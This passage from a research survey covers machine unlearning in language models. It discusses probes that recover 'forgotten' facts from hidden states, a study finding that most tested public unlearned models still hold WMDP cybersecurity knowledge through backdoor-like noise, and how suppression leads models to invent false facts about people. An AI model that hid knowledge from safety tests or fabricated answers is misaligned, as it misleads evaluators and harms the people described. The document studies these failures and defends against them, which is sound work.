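The table shows forget quality on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B. Utility is the average overlap with the correct answers on retained and unrelated questions. LUNAR moves hidden states towards those that lead to a refusal.

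| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% | Utility on the 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

TULIP's lead is large here but smaller in other models. On the 10% split with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, TULIP had higher utility than LUNAR but lower forget quality (0.16 versus 0.37).

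Forget quality is calculated from output probabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about the hidden states. The loss also controls only one direction at one layer. A state perpendicular to the vector for "Lisbon" might still encode a Portuguese birthplace in another direction, which later layers could turn into "the Portuguese capital". However, Kim and colleagues report that TULIP still works when questions are reworded, which suggests that it does more than suppress one wording.

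### Reading the answer with a trained decoder

The logit lens can miss information that the hidden state encodes in a form the output matrix doesn't decode. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore train a separate decoder for each layer, starting from a copy of the model's output matrix. Each decoder learns to predict forgotten answers from its layer's hidden states using one part of the forget set, and is tested on the rest.

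One question based on the news articles in MUSE is what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. After unlearning with NPO, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 produced 2005. The decoder also recovered the year after unlearning with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison, and with SAM, a method designed to withstand further training.

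Reisizadeh and colleagues report similar leakage on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. RMU had done well in earlier tests with linear classifiers, which only had to choose among multiple-choice answers. But a decoder that writes free text still recovered forgotten content from RMU's hidden states, so disturbing the order of four options is evidently easier than removing the knowledge behind them.

But the decoder itself can learn a lot. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so its output matrix contains about 131 million numbers. After training on hundreds of similar answers, a decoder of that size may guess some of the remaining ones without using information from the hidden state. Training the same kind of decoder on a model that never saw the articles would show how often this happens.

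Their remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), adds decoders of this kind to the unlearning process. Decoders at several layers simultaneously learn to extract the forgotten answers as well as they can. PARS then trains the model to make these decoders fail, while still applying the usual forget and retain losses.

On TOFU, PARS reduced leakage in single answers to zero by Reisizadeh and colleagues' measure and lowered leak@64 by 82.7%. They also trained the altered models further on a small part of the forgotten news articles. Afterwards, verbatim recall was 61% lower with PARS than with SAM, but the score for knowledge of the articles was only 19% lower.

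For the stag party question, the decoder at layer 28 of the PARS model produced "2 Silicon Valley techies", which contains neither the year nor any sign that the answer should be one. A model retrained without the articles would probably still encode at that layer that the answer is a year, but get the year wrong. PARS may therefore disturb hidden states more than leaving the articles out of training would.

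### Depth and language

Unlearning often fails to carry over from one language to another. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, attribute this to the depth at which a method intervenes. Early layers process language-specific features, middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and late layers prepare the output in a particular language.

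RMU was applied to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, at either layer 2 or layer 30. The model had to forget high school chemistry and retain history and law. Training used English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the seven languages tested.

| Language | Chemistry: original | Layer 2 | Layer 30 | History and law: original | Layer 2 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
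| English (in training) | 86 | 2 | 86 | 84 | 63 | 84 |
| Spanish (in training) | 74 | 2 | 74 | 66 | 43 | 66 |
| German | 68 | 0 | 69 | 58 | 1 | 58 |
| French | 78 | 0 | 76 | 63 | 10 | 63 |
| Italian | 80 | 2 | 76 | 62 | 0 | 62 |

The change at layer 2 removed the correct chemistry answers in every language, but it also ruined the history and law answers in the languages absent from training. The change at layer 30 had almost no effect on chemistry, history, or law.

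Li and colleagues describe the first outcome as effective erasure. But a model that didn't know chemistry would score about 25% on these four-option questions by guessing. A score of 0% to 2% suggests the model had stopped giving valid answers or was avoiding the correct ones. The 1% score for history and law in German more likely reflects broken output than lost knowledge.

They attribute the failure at layer 30 to earlier layers having already retrieved the answer. That may be true, but Kaleem suppressed answers in GPT-2 by training only the last layer, so the output can still be changed that late. The difference may lie in the loss. NPO acts on the answer's probability, while RMU pushes the hidden state towards a random vector of fixed size. Kim and colleagues point out that a variant called Adaptive RMU, which scales this push to the size of the hidden state, also works at later layers.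 The push in the layer 30 test may therefore have been too weak.

Li and colleagues' method, MUTE, finds layers where the same text in different languages produces similar hidden states and the states don't cluster by language. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 8 to 23. MUTE then changes only one of them. For RMU, this is the earliest layer where similarity between languages peaks, so that the disruption spreads through all later layers. Li and colleagues report near-perfect erasure in up to 12 languages after training in three. They also checked the intermediate layers with the logit lens and concluded that the knowledge was gone, not just masked in the output.

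### Public models that still rank the right answer first

Most of these experiments use models their researchers altered themselves. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, in Anthropic's research fellowship programme, instead examined 23 publicly available model versions that had already undergone unlearning. They used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP, according to Infobae's news report on the study, *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). The models' accuracy on the standard test had fallen towards chance, while their general performance held up.

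The standard test checks which letter, from A to D, the model assigns the highest probability. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct text still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Unlearning can evidently lower the logit of a correct letter, such as "C", and still leave the text of that answer more probable than the text of the other three.

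Fourteen models passed a threshold, but that count doesn't measure how much each one remembered. A model might also rank a correct answer first because of how the answer is worded, without any knowledge of cybersecurity. Infobae notes that the study didn't test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack.

According to press accounts, the methods that did best on the standard test lowered scores by working like a backdoor, a hidden response that only certain inputs trigger. After unlearning, some neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed only weakly active on other text. Their activity added noise that disrupted how the model calculated its answer without removing the knowledge. This noise resembles the random push that RMU gives to hidden states.

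The other group was gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, which is meant to keep later training from undoing the unlearning. Infobae reports that models altered this way seem to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it at the end. These methods also did more damage to performance on unrelated text. In some of the models, reversing a small part of the changes brought back lost answers.

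Inc. Russia, which also covered the study, stresses that the results apply only to the models and methods tested, so they don't prove that complete removal is impossible. Shone and Dunlap suggest isolating hazardous knowledge while the model is first being trained. But Anthropic, writing about a method called GRAM and about filtering training data, warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

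### Comparison with a model that never learned the fact

A trace of a fact in the hidden states means little unless we know what the same test would show in a model that never learned the fact. For comparison, Kaleem used the original model, which knows all the birthplaces it was taught, and trained models from the same starting point without the 48 people to be forgotten. The models with frozen lower layers are a third reference. They certainly still contain the facts, so a useful test should distinguish them from the never-taught models.

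Ordinary questions failed this requirement. Even with reworded questions, the AUROC between the frozen-layer models and a never-taught model was 0.51 to 0.58, close to guessing. Three internal tests did better, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 1.00: linear classifiers trained on the hidden states, the logit lens at middle layers, and relearning. Relearning trains a model on half of the forgotten people and measures how much its answers about the other half improve.

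Kaleem then applied these tests to ordinary unlearning, in which the lower layers can change too. The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B on a scale where 0 matches the never-taught model and 1 matches the original. The linear classifier uses hidden states from about three quarters of the way through the network.

| Model | Linear classifier | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen lower layers | 0.78 to 1.00 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
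| NPO | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 3.2 |

NPO and RMU appeared to have removed the facts when tested with a linear classifier, but the relearning test suggested that much of what the model had learned was still there. The relearning result is convincing for RMU, which had an AUROC of 0.82. It is weaker for NPO, which had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.61, since chance alone gives a standard error of about 0.06 with 48 people in each comparison. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, and NPO met his limit on general damage in all three runs only after he relaxed it.

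These results don't entirely fit the account of late suppression in the press. In Qwen3's middle layers, the logit lens found the forgotten city less likely after NPO than in the never-taught model, so NPO had suppressed the answer well before the final layer. In GPT-2's middle layers, the city was about as likely as in the never-taught model. Shone and Dunlap tested knowledge from pretraining, whereas Kaleem taught small models one invented fact per person, and NPO may well affect the two differently. Either way, a clean result from the logit lens, such as the one Li and colleagues report for MUTE, doesn't prove that the fact was removed.

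The output probabilities gave a clearer signal. Kaleem measured the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the correct city. In GPT-2, a never-taught model averaged −9.0 nats (natural-log units), which corresponds to a probability of about 0.012%. Spreading the probability evenly over the 12 cities would have given −2.5, so the never-taught model was probably confident in a wrong city much of the time. After NPO, two runs averaged −33 and −36. The two GPT-2 models with frozen layers averaged −46 and −28.

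An unlearned model therefore gave the true city a far lower probability than a model with no knowledge of the person would. Part of that drop was general damage, because NPO also lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 10 to 17 nats for 48 control people whose birthplaces none of the models had learned. In GPT-2, the forgotten people's answers fell by a further 8 to 10 nats, so the network must still respond differently to them than to people it never learned about.

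This test needs only output probabilities and, for comparison, a model that was never taught the fact. It flagged every unlearned model Kaleem tried. Kaleem cites a separate study by Yang and Yeung that found a gap of about 2.8 nats in models that had passed tests with trained classifiers.

Measuring how far the hidden states moved was less useful. Under one proposed rule, unlearning counts as specific if hidden states for forgotten content move at least 1.5 times as far as those for other content. LEACE, which provably removes all the information a linear classifier could use, failed this test, while a Qwen3 model whose frozen layers still contained the facts passed.

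### Readable traces and usable knowledge

A successful decoder proves that the hidden state contains information, but the model's later layers may be unable to use it. In Kaleem's frozen-layer models, a linear classifier could still find the forgotten birthplaces, yet the models rarely gave them when asked. The transplant experiment in *TULIP* is stronger evidence of usable knowledge because the oracle's layers turned the hidden state into the answer without any special training. But Kim and colleagues took those hidden states from a model before unlearning, so the experiment shows where the answer forms but doesn't measure how much of it a particular method leaves behind.

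An abnormally low probability is another kind of trace, which can reveal that a model handles questions about Mara Velin's birthplace differently even if nobody can get it to output "Lisbon". That trace may matter in itself for a deletion request, since it shows that her data was once in the model. For hazardous knowledge, the greater concern is whether someone could turn what remains into correct instructions, which neither a probability nor a decoder measures directly.

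An intervention that seems to bring a fact back needs a control. Samanta and colleagues took the absolute value of the suppressed output for feature B, which made it rise again. But it rose more when only the opposite feature, A, was present than when only B was, so the network hadn't recovered the ability to detect B. Similarly, a language model that starts giving "Lisbon" as every author's birthplace hasn't recovered the fact that Mara Velin was born there.

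## Why a suppressed answer is replaced by a false one

When unlearning stops a model from naming Lisbon, the model often names another city instead. Such a fluent, specific and false answer is a fabrication, which most papers call a hallucination. Some fabrications are a side effect of suppression, while others are answers that a redirection method trained the model to give. Researchers disagree about whether a fabrication is a failure, because a model that never saw the data might also invent an answer.

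### From a missing city to an invented childhood

When a model answers "Where was Mara Velin born?" with "Mara Velin was born in", the next word is likely to be a place, because similar sentences in the training data usually continue with a city or a country. Lowering the logit of "Lisbon" does not change this. The tokens with the next highest logits are mostly other cities, because much of what made "Lisbon" likely, such as the words "born in" and a Portuguese name, also makes them likely. In the five-token example, removing "Lisbon" raised the probability of "Porto" from 11.2% to 64.4%. Li and colleagues describe this squeezing effect for whole answers, but here the likely alternative is false.

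After the model writes "Porto", that word becomes part of the prefix, and the following tokens have to fit it. The model might continue: "Mara Velin was born in Porto, where her father worked in the port wine trade, and she spent her childhood summers beside the Douro." No document about her contains these details. They come from what the model learned in training about Porto. The invented childhood is harder to doubt because the Douro does run past Porto and port wine is named after the city.

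If $c$ is the rest of the story and $x$ is the text before "Porto", then

$$p(\text{Porto}, c \mid x) = p(\text{Porto} \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, \text{Porto})$$

Suppression at the position of "Lisbon" changes the first factor. If the second factor stays the same, every story that starts with Porto becomes almost six times as likely (64.4% divided by 11.2%), even though training never targeted the details about the father or the river.

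Softmax also hides how weak the support for the new answer is. The logit of "Porto" is still 4, as it was when the model preferred "Lisbon", and its probability is high only because "Lisbon" has been suppressed. A user who sees the finished sentence can't tell whether "Porto" was the model's original first choice or moved up from second.

This account applies only while the model still responds to the question. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's output depends on each token of the prompt. When unlearning was too strong, the model ignored the prompt and produced nonsense for any input. Fabrication therefore tends to appear when unlearning is milder and the model has lost the answer but can still follow the question. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) cites Tan and colleagues on the same trade-off, in which aggressive unlearning harms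 general performance and cautious unlearning leads the model to fill the gap with new fabrications.

### Fabrication that training teaches directly

A method such as AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible false answers, doesn't need this mechanism because it raises the logit of "Porto" by design. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such training also makes a model less truthful about other subjects. The researchers made two models forget real public figures from the RWKU benchmark, then tested them on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark on unrelated topics. The table shows the percentage of responses without a hallucination.

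| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8 | 81.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 65.7 | 77.2 |
| NPO | 66.2 | 79.5 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 85.1 | 76.4 |
| Fine-tuning on false passages | 38.2 | 70.6 |
| Preference training towards false answers | 44.9 | 33.5 |
| AltPO | 45.4 | 56.6 |

The two suppression methods lowered HaluEval scores by 2 to 5 percentage points, while the three methods that train on false answers lowered them by 11 to 48. Suppression may well cause a model to invent a birthplace for Mara Velin, but it seems to do much less to make the model invent facts about other people. HaluEval doesn't measure how often the models fabricated answers about the forgotten people. The high score for refusals in Llama is also doubtful, because Ye and colleagues suspect that refusing too much raises a model's score on the benchmark.

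They conclude that fitting false targets leaves a lasting tendency to fabricate. But part of the rise in hallucinations may come from lost knowledge, because training on false answers also damaged what the models knew about people they were supposed to remember. In Llama, AltPO lowered accuracy on that knowledge from 92.1% to 52.8%, while gradient ascent lowered it to 79.3%.

The other possibility is that learning any new fact, true or false, has this effect. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it had already learned and facts that were new to it. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on held-out questions fell by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers left the new facts out, its accuracy stayed stable. A false birthplace is also new to the model, so training on it could do the same kind of harm.

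### REDaCT

Direct counts of fabricated answers about forgotten subjects are rare. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, provide one for reasoning models. They wanted to stop forgotten facts from appearing in either the reasoning trace or the final answer without making the model incoherent. Their method, REDaCT, leaves the weights alone and works while the model generates text:

1. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer.
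2. A small classifier with 125 million parameters checks the trace sentence by sentence for forgotten facts.
3. If it finds one, REDaCT cuts the trace just before the first leaking sentence and appends a corrective embedding, a short series of learned vectors that take the place of ordinary token vectors.
4. The model continues from there, and the classifier checks the new text. REDaCT allows up to three such rounds.
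5. The classifier also checks the final answer. If the answer leaks, REDaCT closes the trace, adds the corrective embedding again and has the model write another answer.

To learn the corrective embedding, REDaCT compares three continuations of each shortened trace. One is a refusal written for that question, one is the original leaking text, and one is a piece of reasoning about an author the model should remember. If $L_{\text{idk}}$, $L_{\text{forget}}$ and $L_{\text{retain}}$ are their cross-entropy losses, training minimises

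$$L = L_{\text{idk}} + \max(0,\; 5 - L_{\text{forget}}) + \max(0,\; L_{\text{retain}} - 1)$$

The first term makes the refusal likely. The second makes the leaking text less likely but stops once its loss reaches 5, unlike gradient ascent, which has no stopping point. The third keeps coherent reasoning about other authors likely enough to prevent gibberish, and stops once its loss falls to 1.

The limit in the third term controlled how often the model fabricated. When Maccoby and Wang replaced the 1 with 0, training kept raising the probability of reasoning about other authors until it could exceed that of a refusal. The model then fabricated more often, using material about those authors. With a value of 3 or more, the output was incoherent more often. The increase in fabrication fits the account above, in which a model that can readily produce fluent text of the right kind will use it in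 place of the suppressed answer unless something makes a refusal more likely.

### What the models said instead

Maccoby and Wang ran their tests on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with a reasoning trace for every question. Their main model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the final answers into four groups: leaks, fabrications that contradict the correct answer, incoherent text and refusals. GPT-4o, a second judge, gave the same label to 94 of 100 answers.

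They compared REDaCT with five other methods. Three were gradient ascent, gradient difference (which adds ordinary training on the retain set) and gradient ascent with a KL penalty that keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. The fourth, which they call preference optimization, is ordinary fine-tuning on traces and answers that say "I don't know". The fifth, R²MU, pushes the hidden states of reasoning traces towards a random vector.

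On the 5% and 10% splits, more than 92% of the non-leaking answers from the three gradient ascent methods contained fabricated details. On the 1% split, the rates were 53% for gradient ascent, 100% for gradient difference and 88% for the version with a KL penalty, but that split has only 40 questions and each rate is based on 8 to 15 answers. Training on "I don't know" did not reliably produce refusals either. They made up 74.1%, 12.5% and 42.4% of the non-leaking answers on the 1%, 5% and 10% splits.

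All these rates exclude leaked answers, which were the majority for four of the methods on the larger splits. The next table converts the published rates for the 10% split into counts out of 400 answers.

| Method | Leaked | Fabricated | Refused | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 324 | 72 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient difference | 359 | 39 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 308 | 85 | 3 | 4 |
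| Training on "I don't know" | 334 | 26 | 28 | 12 |
| R²MU | 0 | 1 | 2 | 397 |
| REDaCT | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

After gradient ascent, the model fabricated 72 answers, or 18% of the total. It usually still leaked the forgotten fact, but when it did not, the answer almost never indicated that the fact was missing. The fabrication counts may be too low, because the judge labelled an answer as a leak if any part of it leaked, even when the rest was invented.

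The three gradient ascent methods had high leak rates partly because Maccoby and Wang applied the unlearning loss only to the reasoning traces, so it never directly lowered the logits of the final answers. How a model fails evidently depends on the model as well as the method. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same methods leaked less and fabricated more. Gradient difference fabricated about 200 of 400 answers, and gradient ascent about 172. The version with the KL penalty leaked least of the three, but 47% of its non-leaking answers were incoherent and 42% were fabricated.

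On R-TOFU, R²MU produced almost nothing but repeated tokens and punctuation, which gives reason to reconsider its earlier results. In its original tests on WMDP, it removed nearly all the leaks from reasoning traces, but a classification that counts irrelevant text as safe would also accept an incoherent trace.

REDaCT's perfect score calls for some caution because Maccoby and Wang were testing their own method. Their direct questions came word for word from the forget set, which they also used to train the corrective embedding. At the default length of 16 vectors, the refusals almost exactly matched the ones used in training, so this test mostly shows that REDaCT can reproduce them. A second test used new questions that each drew on about three forgotten answers. None of the final answers leaked forgotten information, and between 93% and 100% were refusals. REDaCT also preserved performance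 on other questions, scoring 0.786 for utility on the 10% split, compared with 0.787 for the original model. It added 5.9% to the response time on forgotten questions and 0.8% on retained ones.

The data were all fictitious author biographies, and no retrained model was included. The comparison shows that the unlearned models fabricated answers, but it doesn't show how often a model never trained on these biographies would have done the same.

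### Facts with many connections

Some facts seem more likely than others to turn into fabrications. Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, relate the outcome to entanglement, meaning how closely a fact connects with other things the model knows. They studied the Harry Potter books and US senators from 2000 to 2010, using four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. For each subject, they built a graph that links people, places and things mentioned together in the source text. They then gave every prompt a score:

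$$E(x) = \sum_{n} f(n) \times 0.85^{\,h(n)}$$

Here $f(n)$ is the number of times the prompt mentions entity $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of links between that entity and the nearest central figure. A prompt with one mention of Harry and one of a minor character two links away scores $1 + 0.72 = 1.72$.

They tested Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method, which trains the model on generic replacements, and another that combines gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set. A panel of language models estimated how much of each response was factual, non-factual or hallucinated. The table gives the coefficients from a statistical model of 28,800 responses. A positive coefficient means the outcome became more likely as entanglement rose.

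| Model | Factual recall | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.89 | −0.87 |
| After training on generic replacements | +0.27 | −0.24 |
| After gradient ascent with KL penalty | −0.57 | +0.58 |

Before unlearning, the models were more accurate on well-connected prompts and hallucinated less on them. Training on generic replacements weakened both relationships. Gradient ascent reversed them, making well-connected prompts the most likely to lose their correct answer and to receive an invented one. Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares many of its parameters with other forgotten facts, so gradient ascent damages those parameters repeatedly. With entanglement held constant, emotional appeals were associated with more hallucination than plain questions were, and appeals to logic or authority with less.

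To test whether entanglement causes the change in recall, Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to mention more or fewer connected names. After gradient ascent, adding names to prompts with low entanglement scores lowered factual recall from 13% to 4%, and removing names from high-scoring prompts raised it from 37% to 62%. But before the rewriting, recall was higher on the high-scoring prompts, the opposite of what the negative relationship predicts. The rewriting also changed more than the score. One prompt about "a spell to protect her friends" became a sentence naming the spell, the people and the battle, which gives the model extra clues.

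The study defines two of its three categories inconsistently. Its text defines non-factual content as plausible but incorrect, and hallucination as fabricated, off-topic or incoherent. The printed instructions to the judges define non-factual content as subjective or unverifiable, and hallucination as fabricated or false. "Mara Velin was born in Porto" would be non-factual under the first pair of definitions and a hallucination under the second. As printed, the instructions also give the judges only the response, without the question or correct answer, so a true statement that didn't answer the question could count as factual recall. The reversal is interesting, but it doesn't cleanly separate invented answers from broken text.

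### Two standards for a wrong answer

Whether "Porto" counts as a failure depends on what unlearning is supposed to achieve. Under a simple definition, the model only has to give a different answer. *LACUNA* (2026), for example, calls unlearning effective when the output differs substantially from the original answer, and adds separate requirements for paraphrased questions and retained knowledge. Both "Porto" and gibberish meet the requirement for a different answer. Maccoby and Wang found a similar problem in R-TOFU's original score for reasoning traces. Its two similarity measures gave R²MU's broken output a better forgetting score than REDaCT's refusal on 385 of 400 questions.

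The retrained model is a stricter standard. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that "machine unlearning" should refer only to methods that aim to match it.

The best argument for this standard is that it ties unlearning to the definite question of what the model would have been like without the data. Other goals require someone to decide where forgetting should stop, such as whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still output that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. Retraining settles such cases without a new rule for each one. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still give partly correct answers, whereas a model that refuses everything can score perfectly on tests of word overlap while behaving nothing like a retrained model. They consider refusal a legitimate goal, but distinct from removing the influence of data.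 If models trained without data about Mara Velin tend to guess a city, a guess from the altered model is not evidence that her data still affects it.

Another argument for plausible wrong answers is practical. *MEOW* (2024) classes refusals, blank responses and nonsensical responses as "hard unlearning". It prefers "soft unlearning", in which the model gives incorrect but understandable answers, because hard unlearning would make a general-purpose chatbot worse to use.

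However, a model can give a false answer and still differ from a retrained model. Suppose models retrained without the data would name Lisbon 20% of the time, Porto 12% and many other cities the rest of the time. A model that names Porto 64% of the time is far from that distribution, and its preference for Porto may come from having learned that Mara Velin is Portuguese. Fabrications can contain part of the truth in this way, as when SHRED's answer gave Rajeev Majumdar a false birthday in the correct year. Judging a fabrication acceptable under the retrained-model standard therefore requires comparing how often the two models give each false answer.

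The answer "Porto" fails an honesty standard even if a retrained model would give it, because the model misleads the reader by presenting a claim as fact without good evidence. Yuan and colleagues add that nobody can predict how an ideal retrained model would behave, because retraining a large model to find out is impractical. A user who receives a slightly wrong answer also can't tell whether unlearning caused the error.

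Ordinary hallucinations are hard to prevent because developers don't know in advance which questions a model will get wrong. After unlearning, they do know, because the forget set lists the facts the model should no longer be able to state. Letting the model guess about those facts is therefore hard to defend, which is another argument for the honesty standard.

The behavior of TOFU's retrained models is also a weak justification for guessing, because they trained on thousands of questions about fictitious authors, nearly all with specific answers, and saw very few examples of admitting ignorance. A retrained model that had also learned to say when it doesn't know something might satisfy both standards.

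The retrained model is the better reference for checking whether someone's data still affects a system, but it is a poor guide to what a chatbot should tell the public about a living person, because a chatbot that matches it may also repeat its mistakes.

### False statements about real people

If the suppressed fact is a birthplace, the replacement will probably be another place, and the damage may be slight. If it is an illness, the most likely replacement is another illness, so someone who asks a company to delete a medical detail could then find its chatbot reporting a diagnosis they never had. A question about a criminal charge could likewise lead to a different charge, and in both cases the false answer may be worse for the person than the truth.

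A fabrication may also appear alongside true details that make it more believable. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 fictitious authors, then used gradient ascent on only five of the ten facts. Word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.99 to 0.42 for those five. For the other five it fell to 0.63, about the same as for authors who were not targeted for forgetting. Forgetting some facts about a person therefore didn't damage the other facts about that person more than it damaged facts about other people. A biography from such a model could combine a false birthplace with accurate information about the author's books and family.

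The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

More suppression is a poor way to correct such an error. *Confess What You Know* includes in the set to be forgotten claims that a model repeats consistently, even if they are false, because users will still see them. But suppressing a false answer, like suppressing a true one, leads the model to give the next most likely answer. If "Porto" is suppressed as well as "Lisbon", the most likely city is "Madrid".

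## Training the model to say that it does not know

An unlearning method can make an admission of ignorance the most likely response instead of suppressing each false answer in turn. JensUn trains the model on refusal text, and REDaCT steers it towards a refusal during generation. The four methods in this section try to link the refusal to an actual loss of the fact.

### What honest unlearning requires

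Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, define honest unlearning by two requirements. The model has to stay as capable and as honest as before on retained knowledge. It also has to lose the forgotten knowledge, admit that it lacks it, and give the same answer when asked again. A response about forgotten material is dishonest if it does any of the following:

- confidently reconstructs the fact
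- puts an invention in the fact's place
- refuses once, then drops the refusal after a rewording or a mild follow-up

A refusal also fails if the model still knows that the answer is Lisbon.

How often a model answers "I don't know" can be misleading. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, E, to the biosecurity questions in WMDP. After unlearning with NPO, an 8-billion-parameter model chose E 71.0% of the time. When they replaced the text of E with "I like the weather in California", the model chose it 71.1% of the time, so it was favoring the letter E regardless of what the option said.

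### Attention Shifting

In a transformer, the hidden state at one position draws on other tokens through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives the available tokens weights that add up to 1. After "Mara Velin was born in", a head that puts most of its weight on "Mara", "Velin" and "born" can help retrieve the birthplace. Attention Shifting, the method of Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, moves that weight to other tokens:

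1. It marks the tokens that carry meaning. For TOFU, these are mainly nouns, verbs and names. For messier web text, the method masks each token and measures how the entropy of the prediction changes.
2. It computes new target weights for the forget set. If $a_j$ is the original weight on token $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 for marked tokens and 0 for the rest, the target is

$$\hat a_j = \frac{a_j(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_k a_k(1-\lambda m_k)}$$

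3. It trains small added modules until the attention in every layer and head is close to these targets.
4. On the retain set, it trains towards slightly higher weights on the meaningful tokens.

The full loss is $\alpha L_{\text{suppress}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{retain}}$, where each part is a KL divergence between actual and target attention.

The strength $\lambda$ has to be very high. Suppose the marked tokens hold 90% of a head's weight. They still hold 64% with $\lambda = 0.8$, and their share drops to 8% only at $\lambda = 0.99$. This may explain why Tan and colleagues found hallucinations in 48% to 62% of answers for values from 0.2 to 0.8, and none at 0.99.

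At that setting, Llama 2 7B forgot five TOFU authors. GPT-4 judged the answers and found no leaks or hallucinations. The forgotten tokens were missing from the model's five most likely predictions 97% of the time, compared with 47% for ULD. Accuracy on other fictitious authors rose from 0.70 to 0.76, but accuracy on general knowledge fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

Neither part of the Attention Shifting loss contains a refusal. When asked where Evelyn Desmet was born, the model answered "Nobody knows." The correct answer is Brussels, and ULD gave London. The model answered other questions with "blank." and "nobody." In the same comparison, gradient ascent with a retain term produced the word "nobody" over and over, so the short answers from Attention Shifting may be mildly broken output that resembles a refusal. "Nobody knows" is also false, whereas "I don't know" would describe only the model's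 own knowledge.

### Flattening multiple-choice answers

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, treat forgetting as a matter of uncertainty. If $Y$ stands for the possible answers to a question $x$, and $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over them, unlearning should give

$$H_{\text{unlearned}}(Y \mid x) \approx H_{\text{retrained}}(Y \mid x)$$

A model trained to answer "Porto" is as certain as it was before, so it fails this test. Sun and colleagues call such training obfuscation, because it adds false associations and may leave the true one in place. They tested WHP+, which builds on Eldan and Russinovich's method and trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name swapped in. The model gave wrong answers to open questions but still picked the right answer from five options 36.7% of the time. It also answered "yes" to every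 yes-or-no question about the people it was trained to forget, whether the correct answer was yes or no.

Their own method, DF-MCQ, flattens the model's answers to multiple-choice questions:

1. The model writes 20 passages about the person to be forgotten.
2. A language model turns the passages into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Nobody has to mark the correct answers.
3. Training makes the letters of the options equally likely.
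4. On questions about other people, training keeps the letter probabilities close to the original model's.

With $P$ for the model's distribution over the letters and $U$ for the uniform one, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{\text{forget}} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, U) + \sum_{\text{retain}} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{original}})$$

The first term is the same as in Yuan and colleagues' maximum entropy method, but it covers a handful of letters instead of the whole vocabulary. If the model gives Lisbon's letter 90% and each of the other four 2.5%, the loss for that question is 1.15, and it is zero when every letter has 20%. The developer doesn't have to risk random tokens by flattening the model's predictions in ordinary sentences.

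Sun and colleagues used DF-MCQ to remove knowledge of ten real people, in five groups of two, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The altered model refused 92.7% of open questions about them, compared with 9.2% for WHP+. With Qwen 2.5 7B, DF-MCQ produced a refusal rate of 88.2%. The training data contains no refusals. Sun and colleagues argue that the easiest way to flatten the answer probabilities on hundreds of questions is to drop the knowledge, and that the model then responds as it already did when it lacked an answer, by saying that it does not know. But they also adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write a passage about the person, so the high refusal rate is partly due to that tuning.

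### ReVa

Gu and colleagues start from a model that has already undergone RMU, which removes correct answers but leaves the model prone to inventing new ones. ReVa, their addition, replaces RMU's random vector with one associated with refusing:

1. The RMU model reads 20 questions that it can't answer, such as how many neurons are in a particular John Smith's brain. A system prompt tells it to admit uncertainty.
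2. ReVa records the hidden state just before the response begins and averages it over the 20 questions. The result is the refusal vector $r$.
3. Training moves the hidden states for the forget text towards $r$, while a retain term protects the model's processing of Wikipedia text.

For a text of $T$ tokens with hidden states $h_t$ at the chosen layer, and a scaling factor $c$, the forget loss is

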